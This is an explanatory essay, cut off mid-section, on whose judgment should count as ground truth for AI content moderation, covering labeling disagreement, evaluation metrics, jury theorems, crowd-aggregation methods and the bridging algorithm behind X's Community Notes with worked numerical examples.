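# Public judgment as ground truth for AI moderation decisions

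## What would make a moderation decision correct

Content moderation means deciding what may appear on an online platform and in what form. A platform can remove a post, label it, demote it so that fewer people see it, or leave it up. Software makes a growing share of these decisions. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June 2026, and the company aimed to automate at least 90% of the work for some kinds of violation by the end of the year, according to Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*.

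Older moderation software mostly scored text. Perspective API, which many sites used, gave each comment a score for how toxic a reader was likely to find it. That tool is being phased out, and *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes how platforms are turning to language models that read a written policy when making each decision. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in the policy of Bluesky, a smaller social network, and more than 26,000 in Meta's. An automated screen usually comes first. On X, Meta and TikTok, a classifier blocks severe material such as calls for violence, may pass uncertain cases to a human queue, and lets the rest through, according to Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025) in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*. Users can report what gets through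 or propose a note correcting it.

Meta says its newer models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and often take down posts that should have stayed. Both accounts could be true. An error count means little until someone has decided what the right answer was in each case, and Meta and its employees may have judged that differently.

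Engineers call those settled answers ground truth. The term comes from mapping, where a surveyor on the spot checks what an aerial photograph seems to show. Developers train a moderation system by giving it many posts with the answers attached and adjusting it until its outputs match. They then grade it by running it on posts whose answers it has not seen and counting the matches. A language model that works from a written policy can skip much of the training, but developers still need ground truth to grade it.

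Moderation decisions have no physical ground truth to check, so researchers rely on human judgments, and they differ over whose to use. For a test set of 4,000 Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues used labels from two co-authors, with a third settling disagreements. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) uses five years of Reddit moderation logs and treats the last action on each comment as correct. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) checks its labels against the majority view of five annotators.

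### One post, three questions

Suppose a user writes, "The measles shot killed 900 kids in this state last year. Only brain-dead sheep still line up for it." The state's records show no such deaths. The platform has two relevant rules. It removes false medical claims that recommend a dangerous treatment, and it removes insults aimed at a named person.

The fact question is whether the claim is true, and it is not. The rule question is whether the post breaks a written rule. It does not, because it recommends no treatment and names nobody. The norm question is whether the platform ought to allow such a post. Many people would want it to carry at least a correction, some would want it removed, and others would leave a crude opinion about vaccines alone. A reviewer who leaves the post up has therefore applied the rules correctly, but has left a false claim in circulation and may have done the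 wrong thing. The three answers can also combine differently. If the user had accurately reported a vaccine recall and called the health minister a brain-dead sheep by name, the claim would be true and the post would break the insult rule, but plenty of people would still want it to stay.

Death records can help answer the fact question, and the policy text and past rulings can help answer the rule question. People's views about speech and harm are relevant to the norm question, though people dispute whether those views settle it or only inform it. Real decisions involve all three questions. When a platform removes a post under a medical misinformation rule, it judges that the claim is false and that the rule covers it, and whoever drafted the rule had already answered the norm question of whether such claims should be removed. A rater asked only "was this decision right?" could be answering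 any of the three.

Asking people whether an item breaks a rule gives different labels from asking whether it has the features the rule prohibits, even when logic suggests the labels should match. For *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to label 2,000 items in each of four settings: office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments on a forum. For each item, 20 people said only whether certain features were present, such as obscene language in a comment. The researchers then counted any listed feature as a violation. Another 20 people read the rule and said whether the item broke it. These direct judgments produced fewer violations in all four settings, by an average of under 8 percentage points for comments and clothing and between 15 and 20 points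 for meals and dogs.

Models trained on the feature labels showed the same gap. They flagged more than the people who had judged the rule thought they should, and they lost as much accuracy as when the researchers corrupted 20% to 40% of the training labels. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm somebody. The two labeling methods gave significantly different results on only 3.5% of individual comments, or about 10% when the people spotting features knew the context. The experiment is good evidence that a description of content cannot replace a ruling on it, but it provides little evidence about misinformation, because the factual questions covered what a comment contained and not whether its claims were true.

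A written rule can also permit more than one answer. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) found that when a model appeared to miss a violation on Reddit, its decision was defensible under the written rules about 80% of the time.

### Where the public comes in

Public judgment enters an AI moderation system in several ways. Developers train the system on labels, which they often buy from crowd workers such as those on Mechanical Turk, and use similar ratings as the correct answers when testing it. These raters never decide what happens to a live post. They may not know which rule or system their answers will be used for, which matters because ratings depend heavily on how the question is worded.

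Live verdicts let users directly influence the outcome. A platform can convene a jury of users to decide a case, or run a system like X's Community Notes, in which users write notes on posts and other users rate them. An algorithm uses the ratings to choose which notes appear, looking for approval from people who usually disagree.

Complaints are the oldest way for public judgment to reach platforms. Users report posts they think should be removed, and appeal when a platform removes their own. Augenstein and colleagues note that platforms use reports to find content that automated screening missed and to adjust policy. Sometimes the number of reports is itself the reason for a removal. Alipour and colleagues found "removed with 10+ reports" among the explanations that Reddit moderators and bots logged. Complaints can expose wrongful removals and posts that should have come down, but they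 are a skewed measure of error because they provide little information about posts that nobody contested.

How far to trust these judgments became a practical question in January 2025, when Meta announced that it would replace its independent professional fact-checking program, starting in the United States, with notes written by users on X's model (Associated Press, *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes*, 2025). According to PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization in the program, fact-checkers chose claims, investigated them with primary sources, interviews and data, and rated them. Meta then reduced the spread of content they had found false or misleading. Meta said the program was biased and had suppressed ordinary political commentary, which the fact-checkers dispute. Meta does not automatically demote posts that carry a note, so the penalty is lighter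 than before. But users now decide which posts carry a correction, which Meta had left to professionals.

### Counting the mistakes

Anyone with ground truth can sort a system's decisions into four groups. The counts below are from an invented example of 1,000 posts, 50 of which deserve removal.

| | Should come down | Should stay up |
|---|---|---|
| System removes | 40 | 20 |
| System leaves up | 10 | 930 |

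The 20 posts that the system wrongly removed are false positives, and the 10 that it wrongly left up are false negatives. Precision is the share of removed posts that deserved removal, here 40 out of 60, or 0.67. Recall is the share of posts deserving removal that the system removed, here 40 out of 50, or 0.80. The system decides 970 of the 1,000 posts correctly, but a system that never removed anything would decide 950 correctly.

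For that reason researchers often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 in the example is 0.73. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a system cannot earn a high F1 by doing well on only one measure. On a random sample of 1,000 posts, Majumdar and colleagues found that everything Bluesky's own moderation system flagged deserved a flag, for a precision of 1.00, but that it caught only 12% of the posts it should have flagged. The ordinary average of those two figures is 0.56, but the F1 was 0.22. The best language model in the comparison had a precision of 0.55, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.60.

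The model did much better on that score, though it also flagged nearly as many harmless posts as harmful ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad it is to silence someone wrongly compared with leaving abuse up, and F1 gives the two errors equal weight. The human labelers also judged only 2.7% of the sample unsafe, about 27 posts, so changing the label on one of them could move recall by nearly four points.

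### When the labels are wrong

The usual check on labels is whether different people give the same ones. The simplest measure is pairwise agreement: take every pair of raters, find how often the two match, and average. Five raters make ten pairs. Raw agreement flatters, though, when most posts are harmless. Two people who each flag 5% of posts at random will agree on about 90% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

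kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two co-authors who labeled the Bluesky posts reached 0.81, but the collection included 1,000 posts from verified organizations, none of them harmful. When two of the authors judged which of two models had made the better decision, looking only at posts where the models disagreed, kappa fell to 0.27. People agree much less about the posts that determine which of two good systems gets the better grade than they do about easy posts.

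Working moderators also disagree with each other. Across 24 Reddit communities and 4.3 million logged actions, Alipour and colleagues found that moderators had disputed roughly one case in seven. Most of those communities were political or contentious, and all had chosen to publish their logs, so the rate may well differ elsewhere. In 87% of the disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a human last, and the human had usually restored what the bot removed. The researchers interpret this as a sign that bots remove too much. That is plausible, but it relies on their decision to treat the last action as ground truth, which means that whoever acted last is correct by definition.

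Disagreement among raters means different things for questions of fact and questions of policy. If five people split three to two on whether a vaccine killed 900 children, at least two of them are mistaken, and a better-informed panel might not split. If they split three to two on whether a platform should host the claim, the split may be the most accurate answer. A majority label discards the split, and *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) objects to single labels for ambiguous content for this reason. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. If all five raters believed the same rumor, they would agree and all be wrong. Adding more judges does not cancel a mistake that judges share, which is called correlated error.

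Errors in the labels limit how accurately a score can measure a moderation system's performance. If 50 of the same 1,000 posts deserve removal and the labels are right 98% of the time, the labelers would miss one of the 50 bad posts and wrongly mark 19 of the 950 good ones for removal, so 68 posts would carry a "remove" label. A flawless system would remove all 50 bad posts, and 49 of those removals would match the labels, giving it a precision of 0.98, a recall of 0.72 and an F1 of 0.83. A system that reproduced every labeling error would score 1.00 on all three measures and rank higher. Collecting more posts with the same flaw in their labels would make this wrong ranking look more certain.

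### Evidence, stand-in or standard

People who defend public judgment as ground truth can mean quite different things by it, and each needs its own defense.

The most modest claim is that public judgment is evidence of correctness. On this view, a correct answer exists whatever the crowd thinks, and the crowd's verdict makes one answer more probable. Suppose a crowd marks as false 80% of the false claims it sees and 20% of the true ones. Its verdict is evidence because it marks false claims as false four times as often as true ones. How likely that verdict is to be right depends on how common false claims are. If half of all claims are false, a claim that the crowd marks false is false 80% of the time. If only one claim in twenty is false, the figure drops to 17%, and a platform that acted on every such verdict would be wrong about five times in six.

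A second claim is that public judgment is the best available substitute for a correct answer, which nobody can obtain at scale. Augenstein and colleagues cite 439 independent fact-checking projects in 111 countries as of May 2024, far too few to check more than a small fraction of what people post. The public could be a mediocre judge and still be the best one available. The argument fails once a more accurate method becomes cheap enough, whether it uses professionals, software or both.

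The strongest claim is that public judgment makes a decision correct. On this view the public cannot be mistaken, but a survey can misrepresent its judgment by leaving people out or asking a loaded question. The claim is hard to believe for fact questions, since no vote changes how many children died, but it has serious defenders for norm questions. Whether it applies to rule questions depends on the rule. A policy against what "a reasonable person would find degrading" makes public judgment part of the rule, while a ban on posting home addresses does not.

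A team that uses ratings as evidence of the correct decision can easily start treating them as the standard without noticing. It gathers ratings because they are informative, trains a model on them, grades the model against more of them, and reports every mismatch as the model's error. No result could then show that the raters were wrong. Legitimacy, which is whether people accept a decision-maker's right to decide, can be confused with correctness in a similar way. Users may accept a correction from other users that they would resent from a professional. That is a reason to let users write corrections, but it does not make the corrections true. Augenstein and colleagues see a conflict here between facts as something people negotiate and facts as something they discover, and ask whether democratic legitimacy and truth can coexist in moderation at all.

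There are four positions on how far to rely on public judgment. The first holds that the average of many ordinary people's judgments is reliable, because individual mistakes cancel out when enough people answer separately. The second counts only agreement across political divides, because people on the same side tend to make the same mistakes. The third relies on evidence and written rules, and treats public opinion, however widely shared, as at most a reason to look closer. The fourth holds that the public's judgment about what a platform should allow can't be wrong, because there is no correct answer independent of it.

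## The case for trusting the average of many ordinary judges

People who trust the average treat it as an estimate of the right answer, and that estimate can be far more accurate than a typical judge's.

The best-known demonstration comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, England, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, analyzed 787 of the entry cards. He used the median, the guess in the middle of the ranked list, because a majority of competitors would reject any other figure as too high or too low. He reported a median of 1,207 pounds and a true weight of 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, used Galton's working papers to correct the median to 1,208 pounds and the ox's weight to 1,197. The mean of the guesses was also 1,197 pounds.

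The individual guesses were much worse. Half the competitors missed by at least 35 pounds, and only one got the weight exactly right. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the guesses spread, was about 62 pounds. If 787 people guess independently with that spread and no shared tendency to guess high or low, their mean will typically miss by about 2 pounds, which is 62 divided by the square root of 787. A mean close to the true weight was therefore to be expected, though an exact match was lucky.

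Galton thought the result reflected well on democratic judgment. Perry-Coste (1907) objected in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum* that the crowd was made up of experts. Galton replied that 800 entrants were too many to be mostly experts and that some guesses were wild, but he admitted he had no facts to test this. The entrants were also competing for a prize, and Galton described their judgments as "uninfluenced by oratory and the like". Few people who rate posts about vaccines or elections work under those conditions.

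### From a weight to a verdict

A moderation decision is usually a choice between options rather than an estimate of a number, so the crowd votes. The mathematics of such votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each judge independently has the same probability, above one half, of being right. If the number of judges is odd, which rules out ties, the majority is more likely to be right the more judges there are, and its accuracy approaches 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the judges to repeated tosses of a coin biased toward the truth.

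With three judges the calculation is short. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, so if each is right with probability p:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.6 that comes to 0.216 + 0.432, or about 65%. Larger panels work the same way, with more combinations to add up.

| Each judge is right | 3 judges | 11 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 65% | 75% | 98% |
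| 55% of the time | 57% | 63% | 84% |
| 45% of the time | 43% | 37% | 16% |

The case for ordinary judges rests mainly on the top row. Three professionals who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. About 41 amateurs at 60% would match them, and 101 would beat them. A platform with millions of users can find 101 amateurs for a disputed post more easily than three fact-checkers, and it doesn't have to work out which of them know the most. Larger crowds can make up for weaker judges, but the number needed rises quickly. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives a bound in which the number of judges needed for a given reliability grows with the inverse square of their margin over one half, so a crowd at 55% must be about four times as large as a crowd at 60%.

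The argument also extends beyond two options. When judges choose among all four moderation options, few may pick the correct one. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a proof by List and Goodin that the most popular option still converges on the correct one as the number of judges grows, if each judge is more likely to choose the correct option than any single wrong one. For example, a 30% chance of choosing correctly is enough if the chances of choosing the three wrong options are 25%, 25% and 20%.

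The bottom row of the table follows from the same arithmetic. When judges are wrong slightly more often than right, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this in an image-labeling experiment that varied how common the target was and pooled one, three, five or seven judgments for each image. Error rates rose with more pooled judgments in the blocks where the target was rarest and in those where it was most common.

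Violations are rare in moderation, so a rater who approves every post is right nearly all the time. But a majority of such raters would miss every violation. Judges therefore need to be better than chance on the posts that should come down and, separately, on the posts that should stay up, which high overall accuracy doesn't guarantee.

### How many judges a crowd is worth

Independence is harder to secure than competence. Suppose many judges each estimate how harmful a post is. Let the variance of each judge's error be σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are always identical. The variance of the average of n judges is then:

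σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The part with n underneath shrinks as the crowd grows, but the ρ in front of it stays put. An average of m fully independent judges would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent judges that the crowd is worth:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.2, ten judges are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, a hundred to 4.8, and a thousand to 4.98. The limit for a crowd of any size is 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, which here gives five. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones. The formula describes averages and is only a rough guide to majority votes. Five independent judges who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority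 about 68% of the time. By that estimate, a thousand correlated amateurs would do worse than one professional who is right 80% of the time.

Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all judges share equally. If a notice beside the ox had led every competitor to guess 50 pounds too high, the average would have been 50 pounds too high however many people guessed. Averaging may also barely reduce biases that judges only partly share. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes a panel of twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging cuts their random noise to 0.29 of one evaluator's, but it reduces their bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. Someone who ran the panel twice would get nearly the same answer both times and might mistake that consistency for accuracy.

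In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly AI judges' errors correlate. Nine language models from seven developers, all released in 2024 or 2025, decided how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on the main dataset, making the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges of the same accuracy. Platforms that replace a crowd of people with a panel of models should expect correlated errors too.

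Kohli estimates that ten human labelers on the same tasks were equivalent to between four and six independent judges. That estimate is probably too high, because Kohli took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct, so any mistake that most of them shared counted as the right answer.

### What deceptive content attacks

The case for averaging depends on judges who are right more often than wrong, make independent errors and share no bias. Keeping judges apart doesn't guarantee independent errors, because two people who have never met can both believe the same edited video. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes, and they include shared evidence, language and assumptions.

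Suppose the evidence that ordinary people can see points the right way for 80% of claims, and each judge is right 70% of the time on those. For the other 20%, the evidence is misleading and each judge is right only 30% of the time. Each judge is then right 62% of the time overall. Applying Condorcet's theorem to that 62% would suggest that the majority of 101 judges is right more than 99% of the time. The majority would actually be right about 80% of the time, because it would get nearly all the straightforward claims right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. Adding judges would not help, because as a crowd grows, its accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the evidence favors the truth, plus half of any cases in which it favors neither side.

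Deception increases the share of misleading cases. Sanderson and Tucker (2021), in *A Modest Ox*, point out that an ox has no reason to hide its weight, while people design false stories to trick readers. A successful fake pushes individual accuracy below one half. It also gives every judge the same wrong reason, which correlates and biases their errors. All three conditions can therefore fail together even if every judge is honest and answers alone. Conformity and organized voting also threaten independence, by letting some judges influence others. Experiments are needed to show how well real crowds judge news articles. In theory, averaging is safest for content whose author isn't trying to fool the judges, such as an open insult or a plain advertisement, and least safe for a forged document.

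### Estimating who is reliable without an answer key

A majority vote gives a careful judge and a careless one the same weight. Giving reliable judges more weight is an obvious improvement, but measuring reliability seems to require the correct answers, which the platform is trying to find. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate reliability without them for patient records, where observers make errors and nobody knows the patient's true response.

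Their method usually starts with the majority vote as a provisional answer for each post, then alternates between two steps. The first step uses the provisional answers to estimate how often each judge flags posts that apparently break the rule and how often the judge flags posts that apparently don't. The second step uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each post breaks the rule. The new probabilities then replace the provisional answers, and the two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing appreciably.

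Suppose one post in ten breaks the rule, and the method estimates that Ana flags 90% of violations and 5% of harmless posts, while Ben and Carl each flag 40% of violations and 30% of harmless posts. Ana flags a new post, and Ben and Carl don't. Ana's flag is 18 times as likely for a violation as for a harmless post (0.90/0.05). Ben and Carl hardly distinguish the two, so each of their votes lowers the odds of a violation only slightly, by a factor of 0.86 (0.60/0.70). Starting from odds of 1 to 9, the three votes bring the probability of a violation to about 60%, so a majority vote would probably have been wrong to leave the post up.

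Dawid and Skene's method needs judges who label many overlapping items and whose errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve such annotators, five of them expert, five mediocre and two usually wrong. The method recovered the true labels six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. On Kohli's nine language models, whose errors were far from independent, it scored 70.7% on the main dataset, compared with 72.0% for majority vote.

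Correlated errors do more damage to this method than to a simple vote. If a large bloc of judges believes the same rumor, the method can treat their agreement as a sign of reliability and give less weight to the people who saw through it. The ratings alone can't rule this out, because the model fits the votes equally well if "violation" and "harmless" are swapped in its inferred answers and every good judge is treated as an equally bad one. Starting from the majority vote chooses between these two solutions by assuming that the majority is usually right, which is in doubt for deceptive content.

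The method can also overstate how likely its labels are to be correct. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities given for labels with how often those labels were right, across 39 sets of human labels, some about toxic comments. Majority vote was underconfident. When 70% of raters chose a label, it was right more than 70% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method was overconfident, so a platform that used its probabilities to remove posts automatically at 95% certainty would be wrong more than one time in twenty.

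Finally, the method places each item in one of a fixed set of classes. According to *AGORA* (2026), that makes it the wrong model for a quality that varies by degree. The method works well for "contains a home address" but less well for "toxic", since comments range from slightly rude to vicious, and raters who all understand a comment correctly may still differ over where to draw the line.

### The answer more popular than people predicted

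Sometimes the well-informed are a minority on a single question, and there is no record of past answers to identify them. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find the minority's answer. Each person gives their own answer and predicts what share of other people will give each answer. The method then selects the answer that turns out to be more popular than people predicted.

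In one example, respondents judged whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, knowing that it is a large and historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence didn't help, because both sides were about equally sure. However, people who answered yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who answered no expected to be outnumbered, presumably because they knew about Harrisburg and realized that many others didn't.

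Suppose 65 people out of 100 say yes and on average predict that 85% will say yes. The other 35 say no and predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction is about 80%, but only 65% actually say yes. The correct answer, "no", is therefore the surprisingly popular one.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 yes-or-no judgments about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. In the art test, the judges all knew that most art is cheap, so they leaned toward low prices. The average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Majority voting counted their shared background knowledge once for every voter. The method corrected for this by, in effect, lowering the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about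 25%.

Errors fell by 48% on the state capital questions, but those suited the method because each one named a state's most populous city. Errors fell by 14% in the general knowledge study, the only one to use Mechanical Turk workers. Most predictions in that study were close to an even split, which left little room for a surprise.

The proof that the method works assumes that people reason correctly from their own evidence to what others will say, and that an answer gets more votes when it is true than it would if it were false. Prelec and colleagues show that some departures from ideal reasoning do no harm. For example, people who find the prediction too hard and guess 50% only pull the result back toward the majority vote. The researchers also warn that the crowd's evidence may be incomplete or misleading, and that on controversial topics people might lie in their predictions to help their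 side.

A fringe belief could make the method fail even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose 20% of people believe a false vaccine rumor and predict that 25% of others do. The remaining 80% think the rumor is absurd and predict that 10% believe it. The average prediction is 13%, so the rumor is more popular than expected and the method classifies it as true. Like the people who knew about Harrisburg, the believers are a minority and know it. The two groups came by their beliefs differently, but their votes and predictions don't show how.

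### Whether the argument reaches norm questions

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, write that the "main metaphysical assumption" of all jury theorems is that one alternative is objectively correct. A question about Pennsylvania's capital meets this assumption, because the answer is Harrisburg whatever a survey finds. "Should this post be removed?" meets it only on some readings.

The question of whether the post breaks a written rule has a correct answer if the rule is clear enough. The theorem then applies, provided the judges have read the rule and are better than chance at applying it.

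If the question is what most users want, there is also an independent answer, because users have opinions before anyone polls them. But a judge is then competent only in the sense of being likely to belong to the majority. If 52% of users want the post removed, a randomly chosen user who answers honestly is "right" 52% of the time. A random panel of 101 would reach the majority's answer about 66% of the time, and a larger one would do better. This is ordinary survey sampling, which shows that the panel represents the users well but provides no evidence that the users are right.

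If the question is whether the platform ought to allow the post, regardless of what its users want, the theorem needs a moral fact for the judges to detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that this fact can be a standard that a society has constructed, as long as the standard was in place before the vote and doesn't depend on who votes or how. A long-settled norm against publishing a stranger's medical records might qualify, but a new dispute over AI-made images of politicians probably wouldn't, because the society hasn't settled it yet. Even where a standard exists, someone has to show that ordinary judges track it better than chance, and their answers can't be checked against a measurement the way guesses of an ox's weight can.

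The more elaborate methods depend on the same assumption. Prelec and colleagues suggest using theirs for artistic merit and legal disputes, where nobody can verify the answer, but their proof assumes that one answer is true and that people have evidence about it. Without a true answer, a surprisingly popular view about a post is only a view that is more common than people predicted. Dawid and Skene's procedure would treat a minority with different values as inaccurate judges and give their votes less weight. Condorcet's theorem also gives no reason to prefer a thousand voters to ten if no right answer exists apart from the vote, because the voters then have no errors to cancel.

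## The case for counting only agreement across political divides

People on the same political side tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging their ratings does not remove those mistakes. Supporters of bridging want platforms to count only the approval that a rater's politics would not explain. Moderate support from both sides can then count for more than overwhelming support from one.

X's Community Notes is the best-known system of this kind. Jay Baxter, the engineer who first led work on the scoring, said in a TED conversation (2026) that the algorithm chooses notes by "looking at agreement from people who have disagreed in the past". His team sometimes calls this "surprising agreement".

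Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn developed the general idea under the name bridging-based ranking. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) quotes their definition, which covers ranking algorithms that aim to "increase mutual understanding and trust across divides". Designers usually do this by measuring how far groups that normally disagree all approve of an item. The definition does not mention accuracy, so anyone who uses bridging to find correct answers is making a further claim.

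Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Prosocial Media*, connect bridging with the Hutchins Commission, a US panel on press freedom that reported in 1947. In their summary, the commission defined news as what people across a diverse society could agree on, and wanted the press to represent divisive opinion with balance. Under this scheme, agreement is a test for factual reporting but not for opinion. Weyl and colleagues therefore want platforms to combine bridging with a fair share of attention for each community.

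### Why an opponent's approval counts for more

Suppose raters approve 90% of the notes that favor their own side, whether or not the notes are accurate. Of the notes that hurt their side, they approve 40% of the accurate ones and 10% of the inaccurate ones. Approvals from raters whose side a note favors are then no evidence that it is accurate, however many there are. A rater whose side the note hurts is four times as likely to approve it if it is accurate, so even one such approval is useful evidence.

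Baxter gave a reason to expect such a gap. He said that someone predisposed to disagree with a note will "fact-check it from every angle possible" before rating it helpful. He believes this is why the notes that pass tend to be accurate, cite primary sources and use neutral language. But he offered no measurements of how raters behave, and his argument depends on opponents approving accurate notes much more often than inaccurate ones. If they approve a note because it is bland, or because both sides believe the same falsehood, their approval is weak evidence that the note is accurate.

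Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes at X, made a different argument, about trust and legitimacy rather than accuracy. He said that before Community Notes, professional fact-checks often took two to four days, reviewers could handle about ten posts or topics a day, and many people did not want technology companies deciding what was accurate. His team therefore gave X no way to overrule the raters.

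### How the score works

The method comes from recommender systems, which predict what films or products a person will like. Baxter had worked on such systems before this one, according to *The Making of Community Notes* (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues). The first full account of the method is *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), titled after the original name of Community Notes. All of them worked at Twitter, as X was then called.

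The software turns each rating into a number: 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The 2022 version used only 1 and 0. A model then predicts the rating r that a particular user u will give a particular note n:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The first term, μ, reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The rater intercept, i_u, is higher for more lenient raters. The rater factor, f_u, and the note factor, f_n, are positions on a line. Their product raises the predicted rating when the rater and note are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept, i_n, is the helpfulness that remains after the model accounts for leniency and viewpoint.

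X uses the product of the two factors to account for partisan approval, whereas a film service would use it to show people more of what they like. X then decides whether to publish a note based mainly on the note's intercept.

The software is not given raters' positions on the left or the right. It starts with rough guesses for every term, compares the predicted ratings with the real ones, adjusts the terms to reduce the squared errors, and repeats. Raters who consistently judge the same notes alike end up close together on the line. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that an earlier comparison with outside measures of ideology in 13 countries found that the line matches a left-right divide. The paper's own analysis found a second divide, apparently over trust in institutions, that a single line cannot represent.

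In the 2022 version, Twitter showed a note if its intercept was at least 0.40 and classed it as not helpful if the intercept was −0.08 or below. Notes in between needed more ratings. The publication threshold is still about 0.4, but *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the later cutoff for "not helpful" as −0.05. X now also requires the note factor to be between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes notes that lean heavily to one side.

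X publishes its code and ratings, so outsiders can check that it follows this rule. Andreou and Sirivianos estimated note intercepts from the public data and tested how well they separated published notes from rejected ones. The intercepts scored 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The note factor alone scored 0.44.

### 90% approval against 75%

A small example shows how a less popular note can win. In it, μ is 0.3, all rater intercepts are zero because every rater is equally lenient, and the two political camps are at +1 and −1.

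All 90 raters in the first camp approve of note A, and none of the 10 in the second camp do. To match those ratings, the model must predict 1 for the first camp and 0 for the second:

0.3 + i_n + f_n = 1

0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0

Adding the two equations gives a note intercept of 0.2, and the note factor is then 0.5. Note A has 90% approval, but its intercept is only half the required 0.4, so X would not publish it. Its factor would also rule it out.

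In each camp, 75% of raters approve of note B. Because the camps don't differ, the note's factor is zero and its intercept is 0.75 − 0.3, or 0.45. X would publish it. Before bridging, Twitter required at least 84% of ratings to be "helpful", so it would have published note A and rejected note B.

With the camps at +1 and −1, the note intercept is the average of the two camps' approval rates, minus μ, so the number of raters in each camp makes no difference. Note A would have the same intercept if 9,000 people in the first camp had approved of it. A pollster does something similar by weighting a lopsided sample so that each group counts equally, but pollsters ask people which group they belong to.

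Two more notes, C and D, show that this is not quite the same as requiring both camps to approve. Each has 90 raters from the larger camp and 10 from the smaller.

| Note | Approval in larger camp | Approval in smaller camp | Approval overall | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.45 | 0 |
| C | 100% | 50% | 95% | 0.45 | 0.25 |
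| D | 70% | 60% | 69% | 0.35 | 0.05 |

Half of the smaller camp rejected note C, but it has the same intercept as note B because everyone in the larger camp supported it. Note D fails despite majority support in both camps. In this example, X publishes a note only if the two approval rates add up to at least 140%, so neither can be below 40%. X could therefore publish a note that most people in one camp rejected, unless one of its other checks stopped it.

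### When only one camp has rated

The example so far leaves out regularization, a penalty on large values that keeps a few ratings from shifting the model's estimates too much. The penalty matters most when only one side has rated a note.

Suppose five raters, all at +1, call a note helpful, and their ratings are 0.7 above μ. The model could attribute the difference to the note being good, which would mean a high note intercept, or to the note suiting the raters' politics, which would mean a high note factor. The ratings fit both explanations equally well. Wojcik and colleagues favored the second explanation by penalizing intercepts five times as heavily as factors, multiplying the square of each intercept by 0.15 and the square of each factor by 0.03. With the raters' positions fixed, the total penalty is smallest when the model attributes five-sixths of the difference to politics. The note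 intercept is then about 0.12, far below the threshold, and 500 more approvals from the same camp would leave it there.

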